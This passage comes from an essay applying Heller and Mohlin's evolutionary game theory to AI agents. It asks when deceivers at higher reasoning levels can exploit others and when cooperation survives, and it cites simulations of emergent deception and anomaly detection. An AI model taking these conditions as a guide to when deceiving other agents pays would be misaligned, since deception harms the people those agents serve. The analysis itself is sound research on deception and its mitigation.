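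More tolerant cooperators avoid this collapse. The reciprocators described earlier cooperate as long as they think their partner is more likely than not to cooperate, so a few unseen defectors don't change their behaviour. An ordinary defector facing a reciprocator earns 1 if its partner recognises it and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 3p. This is more than the reciprocators' 3 only if p is below one third.

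But even perfect visibility does not protect reciprocators from newcomers that defect only some of the time. If cooperators accept a chance t of defection, newcomers that are indifferent between all outcomes can defect with probability just below t and earn almost 3 + t. These newcomers have the lowest cognitive level and deceive nobody, so the cost of deception does not keep them out. Strict cooperators, which accept no chance of defection, are safe from these newcomers, but their cooperation collapses when visibility is imperfect.

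### When equals cannot see each other

An earlier version of the model, in the 2015 draft of Heller and Mohlin's paper, allows a more direct comparison. In it, an agent always deceives a partner of a lower cognitive level, and the cost of a higher level can be arbitrarily small. In the main version of this earlier model, agents of the same level see each other's preferences, and only efficient outcomes can be stable.

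They then tried the opposite assumption, that agents of the same level see nothing of each other's preferences. In that variant, any pair of non-random actions is stable, even an inefficient one, if each player would lose by switching alone. Economists call such a pair a strict equilibrium. Agents of the highest level also play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Deception has the same power and cost in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from whether agents of the same level can see each other's preferences.

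In earlier work on hidden preferences, Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, and Ok and Vega-Redondo, in another 2001 paper, let agents have any preferences over outcomes but let no one observe them. Both pairs found that only Nash equilibria of the game whose payoffs are fitness could survive. In Heller and Mohlin's variant, a more sophisticated agent can see everything about a less sophisticated one, but this one-way view is still not enough to restore efficiency.

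### What survives

Partial visibility does not make defection stable. Heller and Mohlin found that at any level of visibility p above zero, agents of the highest cognitive level in a stable state must satisfy a somewhat weaker form of efficiency. In games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the efficient outcome could be stable.

A population of defectors is unstable because newcomers can invade it with the secret handshake, cooperating only when they recognise one of their own. When two newcomers meet, each cooperates with probability p. Cooperating lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so each earns 1 + 3p − p, or 1 + 2p, on average. Newcomers earn 1 against the existing defectors, who also earn 1. The newcomers therefore do better at any p above zero, though only slightly if p is small. Cooperation is unstable too, so the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state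 when p is strictly between 0 and 1.

The result is much better when the efficient outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone:

| Own action | Partner's action | Own payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 |
| Stag | Hare | 0 | 3 |
| Hare | Stag | 3 | 0 |
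| Hare | Hare | 2 | 2 |

Hunting stag together is efficient, with a total payoff of 8. It is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to hare while the other keeps hunting stag drops from 4 to 3. Hunting hare together is also a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who switches to stag while the other keeps hunting hare drops from 2 to 0.

In a population whose members prefer to hunt stag whatever their partner does, a newcomer cannot earn more than 4 against them. A deceiver cannot make them do anything else, so it also gets at most 4, minus the cost of its ability to deceive. If newcomers hunt hare in a fraction r of their matches with the stag hunters, they lose an average of r per match with a stag hunter. The stag hunters lose an average of 4r per match, but only in matches with newcomers. Newcomers who make up less than a fifth of the population therefore cannot earn more than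 the stag hunters.

None of this depends on agents seeing each other's preferences. Unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here they are safe because no one gains by exploiting them. Heller and Mohlin prove more generally that an outcome is stable at every p from 0 to 1 if it is both efficient and a Nash equilibrium.

In a population of hare hunters, newcomers that hunt stag only when they recognise another newcomer will sometimes fail to coordinate. If only one of the two recognises the other, it hunts stag alone and gets nothing. When two newcomers meet, each earns on average 4p² + 3p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)², or 2 − p + 3p². This is more than the hare hunters' 2 only if p is above one third. A group can therefore keep the worse convention if its members rarely recognise what others want.

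| Outcome | p = 0 | p between 0 and 1 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Unstable | Unstable | Stable if g is at most c |
| Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| Both hunt stag | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Both hunt hare | Stable | Unstable if p is above one third | Unstable |

The cost of deception, c, affects only one of the twelve cases. Applying these results to AI agents is an inference, but if they carry over, the payoffs of an interaction may matter more than the cost of deception. An operator that arranged payments so that cooperation became a Nash equilibrium would not need to make deception costly or let agents see each other's objectives.

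### Rare glimpses and vague clues

In these models, an agent sees either all of its partner's preferences or none of them. Poor visibility can also mean that agents get only vague clues, which has different consequences.

Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, starts from a result of Dekel and colleagues that he calls surprising. Even a strict equilibrium may stop being stable if agents sometimes get a signal that fully reveals their opponent's preferences, however rare that signal is. Illustrating this with hare hunting requires different payoffs from those above, where the handshake works only if p is more than one third. Suppose that hunting stag together paid 6 and hunting hare beside a stag hunter paid 5. Newcomers using the handshake would then earn 2 + p + 3p² with each other, and would do better than the hare hunters at any p above zero.

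Pardo proves that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often agents receive it. The handshake example suggests why. Suppose 51 per cent of newcomers show a certain clue, but so do 49 per cent of the existing hare hunters. A newcomer that hunted stag whenever it saw the clue would hunt alone in nearly half of its matches and get 0 instead of 2. It would meet other newcomers too rarely to make up for this loss.

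An inefficient convention can therefore break down if agents see one partner in a hundred perfectly, even though it would survive if they had only a vague impression of every partner. For AI agents, it could matter whether one can occasionally inspect another's objectives in full or must always guess at them from conversation. Pardo's result does not help cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation there is not an equilibrium in fitness terms.

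### Whether stability is too strict a test

Games like the Prisoner's Dilemma have no stable state when p is between 0 and 1, so Heller and Mohlin suggest using a weaker definition of stability or studying how the population changes over time. This is reasonable because their original definition gives the same result at p = 0.999 as at p = 0.5, although the two populations might behave very differently for a long time.

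The definition leaves out how fast newcomers spread, which can be very slow among tolerant cooperators. If these cooperators accept a 1 per cent chance of defection, newcomers that defect at just under that rate have a lead of only about 0.01. They would need about 460 units of time under the replicator dynamic to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half of it. Defectors that nobody could recognise would have a lead of 1 and need only 4.6 units. But low tolerance is also risky. With p at 0.9, if defectors entered all at once as 2 per cent of the population, these cooperators would defect against every partner, including those they recognised.

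This calculation covers only one kind of newcomer at a time. The claim that a population facing all kinds of newcomers would stay close to cooperation for long is a conjecture. For the case where the cost of deception is too low for a stable state to exist, Heller and Mohlin suggest a different conjecture, that the population might cycle endlessly between a state where nearly all agents have a low cognitive level and play efficiently and one where agents of different levels coexist and play inefficiently. They compare this with the cycles that Wiseman and Yilankaya found in a model with signals and material preferences. Imperfect visibility might produce similar cycles, but that is a further guess.

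Heifetz and colleagues derived conditions for the distribution of preferences that a population approaches in the long run, and showed that their method can be adapted to cases where agents observe preferences imperfectly. Their work supports the case for a dynamic analysis, but does not establish that cooperation would last in a Prisoner's Dilemma with deception.

Simulations provide some evidence that cooperation can evolve while new types keep appearing. In Salahshour and Couzin (2025), *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, each agent put a weight δ between 0 and 1 on its partner's payoff and 1 − δ on its own. Agents played a Nash equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, and those with higher fitness had more offspring. In one set of simulations, defecting against a cooperator gave a payoff of 5. Cooperation evolved when mutual cooperation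 gave each agent more than 4, although agents could still gain by defecting.

The cooperation came from agents altruistic enough to return cooperation but not enough to tolerate defection. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. An agent returns cooperation if its altruism weight δ is above (T − R)/(T − S), and answers defection with defection if δ is below (P − S)/(T − S). At the running payoffs, both thresholds are one quarter, so no weight meets both conditions. This simple altruism therefore produces only agents that always cooperate or always defect, except those exactly at the threshold. The reciprocators described earlier need a different preference, a specific dislike of exploiting a cooperator.

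These simulations are weak evidence against the objection, because their agents know each other's altruism perfectly. Salahshour and Couzin call the ability to recognise others' preferences crucial. They also allow a much narrower range of newcomers than Heller and Mohlin do. When the two thresholds differ, no weight on the partner's payoff can produce the indifferent newcomers that exploit tolerant cooperators. If AI training likewise produced only a narrow range of preferences, cooperation might be safer than the theorem implies, but that would need separate evidence.

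### Caring who the partner is

One reply rests on a proof, but it requires agents with different preferences. Heller and Mohlin's negative result applies to agents that care only about actions. They report that in a model without deception, published in 2009, Herold and Kuzmics let preferences also depend on the partner's type. When preferences are perfectly or almost perfectly visible in that model, any outcome that treats both players alike is stable if it gives each a payoff above the minmax value. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this condition because its payoff is 3 and the minmax value is 1.

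Suppose that agents want to cooperate with their own type and defect against every other type. If they cannot see a partner's type, they cooperate, because the partner is very probably one of their own, so a few unseen defectors do not make cooperation collapse. Newcomers also cannot exploit these agents by defecting only occasionally, because an agent that recognises a newcomer defects however the newcomer behaves. A newcomer of the same cognitive level does best by always defecting, which earns it 4 − 3p. If p is above one third, that is less than the 3 that cooperators earn with each other.

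This makes cooperation much more robust, but discriminating preferences could also stabilise a population in which everyone cooperates half the time and earns 2. Agents also still need to recognise outsiders fairly often, so the proof shows that cooperation doesn't require perfect visibility, but not that it can survive without any.

### When seeing takes effort

All of these results treat p as fixed, but real agents may be able to learn more about a partner by making an effort. Gauer and Kuzmics model this in a 2016 working paper on what they call cognitive empathy. As Heller and Mohlin describe it, players start out uncertain about each other's preferences, and each can make a cognitive effort to privately observe the other's. If agents can do this, they might raise p when it is worth the effort.

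AI agents might see each other's preferences often enough to stabilise cooperation in Heller and Mohlin's model, but this is a conjecture, and the effort of looking is a reason to doubt it. Cooperators that did not bother to look would have an advantage over those that did, as with checking partners in the previous section, so perfect visibility would tend to decline.

In the 2015 variant, easy access to others' preferences is also provably not enough. Inefficient strict equilibria remain stable even when an agent can acquire a full view of less sophisticated partners' preferences at an arbitrarily low cost. However, equally sophisticated agents never see each other's preferences in this variant, so the result does not rule out success with another way of acquiring visibility.

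Heller and Mohlin propose a model that would go further, but leave it for future research. Each type would have its own signal, agents at higher cognitive levels could copy the signals of agents at lower levels, and everyone would draw correct statistical inferences from what they saw. A cooperator's signal would then presumably be reliable while mimics were rare and become less reliable as they spread.

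If an operator, rather than the agents themselves, inspected every AI agent and published the results, an agent would gain nothing by skipping the inspection, and p could stay high. But unless the agents also cared who their partner was, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would meet the theorem's condition only if p were exactly 1.

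## The view that deeper reasoners will exploit shallower ones

In the stable state of Heller and Mohlin's theorem, everyone reasons at the lowest level, and deceivers stay out because deception brings no net benefit. A more pessimistic view assumes that some agents already reason more deeply than others, as AI agents of different size and price presumably would. On this view, the population either settles into a state where deep reasoners exploit shallow ones or never settles. The model partly supports both possibilities, but under narrower conditions than the view suggests.

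### What happens when deception pays

If g is greater than c, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population instead cycles endlessly between naive cooperation and inefficient mixtures of reasoning levels.

The running payoffs show how such a cycle could work. Suppose each level costs 0.8 more than the one below it and a higher level can always deceive a lower one. Then c is 0.8, less than the deviation gain of 1. The table shows one possible path, in which each group of newcomers replaces the population it enters.

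| Existing population | Fitness of its members | Newcomers that spread | Newcomers' fitness when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 cooperators | 3 | Level-2 deceivers | 3.2 |
| Level-2 cooperators | 2.2 | Level-3 deceivers | 2.4 |
| Level-3 cooperators | 1.4 | Level-4 deceivers | 1.6 |
| Level-4 cooperators | 0.6 | Level-1 defectors | 1 |
| Level-1 defectors | 1 | Level-1 agents with a secret handshake | Just above 1 |

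At each of the first three steps, the deceivers exploit the population they enter and cooperate with one another. Once they have replaced everyone else, they have nobody left to exploit but still bear the cost of their level. By the fourth row, all the agents cooperate but are worse off than they would be in a population of plain defectors. An agent that always defects earns at least 1 against any opponent, however deeply that opponent reasons, so simple defectors take over. The handshake then restores cooperation at the lowest level, and deception again gives an advantage.

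The table only shows that a cycle is possible, because other newcomers could arrive first and send the population along a different path. In the cycle it shows, agents would lose something to exploitation while one level displaces another, but most of the decline from 3 to 0.6 would be what they give up to have abilities that no longer give anyone an advantage.

The "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis in evolutionary psychology similarly holds that human intelligence grew because people had to outwit one another. Heller and Mohlin point out that in their model such an arms race can happen only outside equilibrium, or in games with special payoffs.

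### Cycles in other models

Wiseman and Yilankaya found similar cycles of handshakes and impostors, but with a different cause, since their agents do not differ in depth of reasoning. The agents cooperate much of the time in those cycles, which suggests that cooperation need not be rare when there is no stable state.

*Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* (Müller and von Wangenheim, 2019) also proves that cycling can occur, in a model closer to Heller and Mohlin's. Preferences and signals evolve together in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players can signal before they act. Under mild conditions, the population can settle into a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that it keeps repeating, with some cooperation along the way. Agents with different preferences, signals and behaviour coexist. Müller and von Wangenheim suggest that such cycles could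 explain why norms of cooperation rise and fall in societies without an outside shock. The proof makes the cycling half of the conjecture more credible, but it doesn't test the part about cognitive levels because the model doesn't include them.

Cycles of cooperation and defection can arise without deception. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) studied a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and carries a small complexity cost. At some combinations of that cost and the mutation rate, the population oscillates indefinitely. This is probably due to the weakness of costly checking described earlier, since unconditional cooperators displace tit-for-tat, which lets defectors spread again. A rise and collapse of cooperation among AI agents would therefore not be enough to show that deeper reasoners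 caused it.

### Arms races in theory of mind

In Heller and Mohlin's model, a cognitive level is only a number with a cost and a success rate, but several simulations represent the reasoning itself. Researchers use the psychological term "theory of mind" for an agent's ability to work out what others believe and intend. This reasoning can be recursive, as when a buyer considers what the seller thinks the buyer wants. Alon, Barnby and colleagues call the degree to which an agent can reason recursively its depth of mentalising.

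Deeper agents have a built-in advantage in this framework. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that a shallower agent is formally incapable of inferring a deeper agent's intentions accurately, because its model of others cannot represent a partner that reasons further than it can. This is close to the assumption that only higher levels can deceive lower ones. The paper proposes anomaly detection as a defence, since a shallow agent may not be able to infer its partner's intentions but may still notice that the partner's behaviour doesn't match anything it expects. In Heller and Mohlin's terms, a working detector would lower the deceiver's success rate and so raise c, without making any agent reason more deeply.

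*Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* shows deception developing in agents that nobody had told to deceive. A buyer's actions reveal something about its preferences, and a seller tries to learn from them. Both use recursive theory of mind and learn only from reward. The buyers learned to act in ways that revealed less about their preferences, and the sellers became suspicious and reinterpreted what they saw. The victims in Heller and Mohlin's model never learn to do this, so if such suspicion is common, the model overstates how long a deceiver could keep exploiting the same population.

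An arms race also requires selection to favour deeper reasoning. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* used an "Evolutionary Deception Game" to study societies of agents with different levels of theory of mind, and found that deception drives higher levels to emerge. This fits the climb through the first rows of the table above.

However, deeper reasoning can harm the reasoner. In *Between prudence and paranoia*, simulated agents played a repeated ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money and the other accepts or refuses. Agents that reasoned deeply deceived successfully and were sensibly sceptical when their depth suited the opponent. Agents whose theory of mind was too sophisticated for the situation became paranoid and lost trust and reward. Deeper reasoning may therefore reduce an agent's reward in the game as well as require more computation. If so, deception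 would stop being worthwhile at a shallower depth of reasoning than the computation alone would suggest.

The value of deeper reasoning also depends on the setting, as de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) report in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. Deeper reasoning therefore has uses other than exploitation, and a population might contain deep reasoners for reasons unrelated to deceit.

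### Rock-Paper-Scissors

The best theoretical case for lasting exploitation comes from a game in which players gain nothing by cooperating. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a draw. Heller and Mohlin assume that every agent wants only fitness and that a higher-level agent always deceives a lower-level one. The deeper reasoner leads its opponent to play Rock and then plays Paper. Agents of the same level cannot fool each other, so both choose at random and earn 0 on average.

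A mixture of levels can be stable if each step up in level costs less than 1 and some level costs more than 2. The second condition limits how high the levels in the population can go, because an agent can gain at most 2 by always winning instead of always losing.

The costs in the earlier table (0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4) meet both conditions. Solving for equal fitness gives a population with 20 per cent at level 1, 60 per cent at level 2 and 20 per cent at level 3. A level-1 agent loses to the 80 per cent above it and earns −0.8. A level-2 agent wins as often as it loses, so it earns −0.8 after its cost of 0.8. A level-3 agent beats 80 per cent of the population and also earns −0.8 after its cost of 1.6. A newcomer at level 4 would beat everyone but earn only −1.4.

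The deepest reasoners do exploit the others here, but they are no better off than if every agent were at level 1, where each would earn 0. The game only transfers payoffs between players, so the average loss of 0.8 equals the average cost of the agents' levels.

In Heller and Mohlin's second example, a population playing Rock-Paper-Scissors earns close to the game's worst payoff, −1. Being at level 2 lowers an agent's fitness by exactly 1, and being at level 3 lowers it by more than 2. Any division of the population between levels 1 and 2 then gives everybody the same fitness. If 1 per cent of agents are at level 1, they lose to nearly everyone and earn −0.99. The level-2 agents beat that 1 per cent, draw on average with each other, and have 1 deducted for their level, so they also end up with −0.99. Heller and Mohlin prove that a stable population can never earn less than an agent could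 guarantee itself by choosing first and letting its opponent respond. In Rock-Paper-Scissors that guaranteed amount is only −1, so the proof doesn't rule out stable populations that do this badly.

These examples assume that a deceiver can choose which of its victim's best replies the victim plays, which is doubtful for software. Under this assumption, a deceiver can make a victim that is willing to randomise play Rock, because such a victim is also willing to play Rock. But an agent that picked its action with a private random number generator could not lose on average, whatever anyone led it to believe. In a 2014 draft, Heller and Mohlin say that their results would be much the same without this assumption. That seems wrong for Rock-Paper-Scissors, because level-1 newcomers that were indifferent between the three actions and did randomise would earn 0 in a population earning −0.8, and would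 spread. The exploitation therefore needs victims whose choices depend on what they believe about their opponent.

### When agents care who their partner is

When preferences can also depend on the partner's type, agents can punish outsiders for being outsiders, and a stable population may reason above level 1. For this case Heller and Mohlin define an effective cost of deceiving each level n:

c(n) = min (k(m) − k(n))/q(m, n), where the minimum is over all levels m above n.

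The numerator is the extra cost of rising from level n to level m, and the denominator is the chance that an agent at level m deceives one at level n. For n = 1, the ratio is the original c.

A population in which everyone reasons at level n and takes the same action a can be stable if the payoff from a, minus k(n), exceeds the minmax value and the gain from deviating, g(a), is less than c(n).

Suppose that levels 1, 2 and 3 cost 0, 0.3 and 1.5, that higher levels cost much more, and that agents always succeed in deceiving those at lower levels. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable at level 1, because moving up to level 2 costs only c(1) = 0.3 and a level-2 deceiver would earn 3.7. Cooperation is stable at level 2, because moving up to level 3 costs c(2) = 1.2, which exceeds the gain of 1 from deviating. Cooperators at level 2 earn 2.7 each, while a level-3 deceiver would earn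 2.5. A newcomer that cannot deceive the cooperators meets defection and earns at most 1. If agents had preferences over actions alone, this population would be unstable, because a level-1 agent that always cooperated would save the 0.3. Here the cooperators defect against that agent merely because it is different from them.

A moderate depth of reasoning can protect cooperation if it takes little effort to reach and a lot of effort to outwit, but it can protect almost any other behavior too, including the use of an inferior standard. Suppose that agents have to settle on one of three technical standards, worth 3, 2 and 1 to each player if both choose the same one and nothing if they differ. Everyone uses the second. Newcomers who used the secret handshake to recognize each other and adopt the first standard among themselves would normally do better, since they would earn 3 with each other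 and 2 with everyone else. But if the existing agents use the third standard with every outsider, newcomers can earn no more than 1 from them. If newcomers make up a share h of the population, they then earn an average of 1 + 2h and the existing agents earn 2 − h, so the better standard can spread only if newcomers are more than a third of the population.

This is why selection no longer favours efficiency, here or in Herold and Kuzmics's model without deception. Heller and Mohlin report that in that model, preferences that ignore the partner's type, including selfish ones, are typically not stable on their own. Deception narrows the range of possible outcomes. If c(n) is below the deviation gain at every level for every action that is not a Nash equilibrium, only Nash equilibria can survive as the single common action. Almost any outcome above the minmax value can survive if the cost of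 reaching some level is low enough and the cost of deceiving agents at that level is high enough.

### Hawks, Doves and unequal levels

Preferences that depend on type also allow a population in which agents cooperate with their equals and exploit their inferiors. The game is Hawk-Dove, in which each player can take an aggressive or a yielding action:

| Own action | Partner's action | Own payoff | Partner's payoff |
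|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 | 1 |
| Hawk | Dove | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning at levels 1, 2 and 3 costs an agent 0, 0.5 and 1.05, respectively, and a higher-level agent always deceives a lower-level one. Every agent prefers to play Dove with its own type and Hawk with anyone else. When a level-2 agent meets a level-1 agent, it poses as the level-1 agent's type. The level-1 agent then plays Dove, and the level-2 agent exploits this by playing Hawk.

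A population split evenly between level-1 and level-2 agents is stable. Level-1 agents get 1 from each other and 0.6 from the level-2 agents, who deceive them, for an average of 0.8. Level-2 agents get 1.6 from level-1 agents and 1 from each other, for an average of 1.3, or 0.8 after subtracting the cost of reasoning at level 2. If the share of level-2 agents rose to 60 per cent, they would earn 0.74 and level-1 agents would earn 0.76, so the level-2 share would fall again. A level-3 agent that entered the population would exploit everyone but earn only 0.55.

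If all these agents were level-1 Doves, each would earn 1, but that population cannot last because the first level-2 deceivers to enter it would earn 1.1. The deceivers take over half of it and end up earning less than the Doves they first exploited did.

Small changes in cost have a large effect on this balance. If level-2 reasoning cost 0.55, deceivers would make up a quarter of the population and everyone would earn 0.9. At 0.45, they would make up three quarters and everyone would earn 0.7. Above 0.6, they could not enter the population. If AI agents were in this position, making the computation needed for deception cheaper would leave all of them worse off, deceivers included.

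The mixture also does not depend on goodwill between equals. Heller and Mohlin note that a similar population is possible in which agents of the same level play the game's mixed equilibrium, as selfish agents would. With the same costs, half the agents are again at each level, and everyone earns 0.7.

### When exploitation can last

The results differ across the three games because exploitation does a different amount of damage in each. In their 2014 draft, Heller and Mohlin prove a condition for the case where deception always works. Let t be the deceiver's payoff from the game, s the victim's, and w the payoff each agent gets when two of the same level play. When costs rise in small enough steps from one level to the next, agents of different levels can coexist if and only if t + s is at least 2w.

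| Game | Deceiver and victim together | Two equals together | Stable mixture of levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with cooperation between equals | 4 | 6 | No |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0 | 0 | Yes, but the population need not return to it after a disturbance |
| Hawk-Dove | 2.2 | 2 | Yes, and the population returns to it |

If two agents that reason to the same depth produce more together than a deceiver and its victim do, a population that mixes the two depths does not last, as in the proof of Theorem 2. If the deceiver and its victim produce more, the rarer depth has the advantage, so both survive.

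The Hawk-Dove result is therefore less damning than it looks. A Hawk and a Dove produce a total of 2.2, while two Doves produce only 2, so the exploitative pair is the efficient one under the definition used throughout. The deceivers create value, but the cost of deception exceeds it. An operator could avoid that loss by randomly assigning the two roles before each match. Agents that played Hawk in one role and Dove in the other would average 1.1 each without deception. If their preferences concerned only actions, this arrangement would be stable at any cost of deception, because neither player could gain by departing from its role.

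The 2014 draft also sets a limit on how far behaviour in a stable mixture can stray from equilibrium. A newcomer one level above everyone else could deceive the whole population and choose its best action in every match. The mixture is therefore stable only if the extra cost of that higher level is at least as large as what an existing agent gives up by not choosing its best action in every match.

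Rock-Paper-Scissors is also unusual because it is not a generic game. Many pairs of actions give a player the same payoff, and every pair has the same total. Every outcome is therefore efficient, and newcomers have nothing to gain from a secret handshake. Heller and Mohlin point out that after a slight change to the payoffs, their main theorem applies to the game. Only a population of level-1 agents who all play the efficient action could then be stable. With the costs used above, even that population would be unstable, because the gain from deviating would be about 1, which is more than c, at 0.8.

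In practice, the rules of an interaction often create exact ties. When players divide a fixed sum, their payoffs always add up to the same total. In a negotiation with several rounds, many plans lead to the same agreement and the same payoffs. Heller and Mohlin give both kinds of game as reasons to study the non-generic case. Ties make it possible for different levels to coexist but do not guarantee it. A population playing a very nearly zero-sum game might keep its mixture of levels for a long time before drifting away from it, which a test of stability alone cannot show.

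The Hawk-Dove mixture needs agents that treat others differently depending on their type. Given such agents, it works whenever the exploiter gains more than the victim loses, even without ties. If the game has neither such agents nor assigned roles, it has no stable state, because its efficient outcome requires the two players to act differently.

Exploitation also requires victims who can be manipulated into giving something up. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* argues that agents have no interest in reading or manipulating one another unless they can choose their partners, because with a given partner they can only choose whether to cooperate. This is true of agents who want only fitness and will defect in any case. But in Heller and Mohlin's model, a deceiver can use manipulation even without partner choice, because its victims would willingly cooperate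 with the right partner.

### Earlier models of mixed sophistication

Of the earlier economic models that found populations of unequal reasoners, John Conlisk's 2001 model is the closest to the Rock-Paper-Scissors result. As Heller and Mohlin describe it, Conlisk had a fixed number of types, with higher types bearing higher costs, and assumed that the higher type in a match gets 1 and the lower −1, while equals get 0. Much the same balance between winnings and costs produces the stable mixture. Heller and Mohlin instead derive the payoffs from a game in which victims act on false beliefs, and their derivation shows how few games have payoffs of this form.

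Agents that reason to different depths can also coexist in Dale Stahl's 1993 paper on the evolution of "smart" players and Mohlin's 2012 paper on theories of mind. In Mohlin's paper, an agent's depth is the number of times it works out a best reply, starting from the assumption that its opponent chooses at random. Deeper agents predict what shallower ones will do but do not plant false beliefs in them. Finding shallow and deep reasoners together therefore does not prove that the deep ones are deceiving anyone.

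A 2012 working paper by Dimitry Rtischev models two separate abilities instead of a single scale of ability. Heller and Mohlin summarise it as a game between a leader and a follower, where the follower benefits if the leader can see that it is committed to a course of action. Followers can give up some payoff to become transparent, and leaders can give up some to gain "mindsight", the ability to see a transparent follower's strategy. In one equilibrium, committed transparent followers coexist with uncommitted opaque ones, and leaders with mindsight coexist with leaders without it. Some of the payoff that agents give up to see or be seen supports commitment instead of exploitation. This model may suit AI agents better than a single measure of cleverness, because a developer can train the two abilities separately.

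### Agents that play many games

The strongest reason to expect unequal reasoners outside these special games is that real agents play more than one game. Heller and Mohlin raise this point to explain why people differ in cognitive ability even though their theorem puts everyone at the same level. If an agent's fitness comes from many games, some of them non-generic or without a stable state, agents at different levels may coexist, perhaps in proportions that keep changing.

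Part of the reason is that an agent incurs the cost of its level once and can use that level in every game. Suppose that level 2 costs 1.2, that it always deceives level 1, and that higher levels cost too much to matter. A deceiver gains 1 in a Prisoner's Dilemma among cooperators and 1 in a round of Rock-Paper-Scissors against level-1 agents. Neither gain alone covers the cost, so cooperation is stable if the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only game. If every agent plays one round of each, a deceiver gains 2 for the same 1.2 and can enter the population. An AI agent that handles purchases, scheduling and negotiation for its owner might find deception worthwhile even though no single task would repay the cost.

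Adding games makes entry easier, but it does not by itself lead to a lasting mixture. In the combined game a deceiver gets 5 and its victim −1, a total of 4, while two equals get 6 together. By the condition in the 2014 draft, levels would still be unable to coexist, and the population would keep changing. Interactions like Hawk-Dove pull the other way, but weakly. Each one adds 0.2 to the balance, and a Prisoner's Dilemma subtracts 2, so agents would have to play ten of the first kind for every one of the second before a mixture of levels could hold together. (This uses the condition only to compare the existing types with one another. It does not show that such a population could resist every newcomer.)

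When agents face a variety of games, deeper reasoning may also help them without any deception. In a 2016 model by Robalino and Robson, some agents assume that their opponents have lasting preferences, while the rest learn only from the rewards they receive. In a new game, the first kind can use what they already know about their opponents, but the second kind have to start again. Deeper reasoning could therefore raise an agent's fitness on balance, even if the agent deceived no one. The cost condition's assumption that a higher level of reasoning always lowers fitness outside the game would then fail. Agents that had acquired the ability for other purposes could use it to deceive at little extra cost to their fitness.

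## The view that records, partner choice and enforcement carry cooperation

An agent that lies about its aims still has to act, and other agents can remember what it did, look for a different partner or refuse to trade with it. Heller and Mohlin's deception model leaves out these responses because its agents meet strangers once and keep no records. If cooperation depends mainly on records, partner choice and enforcement, the cost of lying about preferences matters less than the theorem implies. How much less depends on whether a liar can also falsify its record, its identity or the rules it appears to follow. The work on enforcement below is about AI, but the theories of records and partner choice are not, so applying them to AI agents is again an inference.

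### Records of what agents have done

*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018), a companion to the deception paper, models agents who meet at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Before playing, each agent sees a few actions that its partner took against earlier opponents, but no agent sees another's preferences. Nearly all agents care only about their own long-run payoff, while a very small share always follow fixed rules. These few matter because some earlier theories relied on agents fearing that one defection would set off an endless chain of others. If even one agent always defects, the others will assume that the chain has already started.

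When agents' past actions are recorded, an agent that defects gains immediately but may lose later, because future partners may see the defection and defect in return. An agent can therefore have a selfish reason to cooperate. It also gains nothing by lying about its preferences, because its partners respond only to its record.

Whether records can sustain cooperation depends on whether defecting gains an agent more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives when some agents follow fixed rules, however many past actions agents see. This is because a clean record identifies a partner who will probably cooperate, and an agent gains most by defecting against such a partner.

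Cooperation can last if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, and agents see at least two of a partner's past actions. Essentially only one pattern of behaviour sustains it. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some agents defect and others cooperate. Some must defect, because otherwise an agent could defect now and then with almost no risk that a partner would see two of its defections. But if all of them did, each defection would provoke at least two more, and cooperation would unravel. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, the payoffs are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −3 for cooperating alone. One agent in six then defects after seeing a single defection.

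The Prisoner's Dilemma in the running example is exactly on the border, because defecting gains 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects. Cooperation can be an equilibrium there, but only defection is evolutionarily stable. Records of an agent's own actions are therefore not enough to keep cooperation stable in this game.

Cooperation can last even if agents learn only whether each of a partner's past meetings ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict, and not who was at fault. This requires the gain from defecting alone to be less than half of what the victim loses. In the running game the gain is 1 and the loss is 3, so the condition holds. To deter a defection, later partners must retaliate with at least a third of a defection on average, since each retaliatory defection reduces the defector's payoff by 3. The victim has the same conflict on its record and suffers the same retaliation,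 so one defection leads to at least two thirds of another on average. The retaliation dies out as long as this figure stays below one. With a gain of 3 and a loss of 4, each defection would lead to at least 1.5 more, and cooperation would collapse.

A record that supports cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma shows what an agent did when its opponent cooperated, but not what it did when its opponent defected. Agents can then punish defectors without damaging their own records, so leaving out this information makes cooperation easier.

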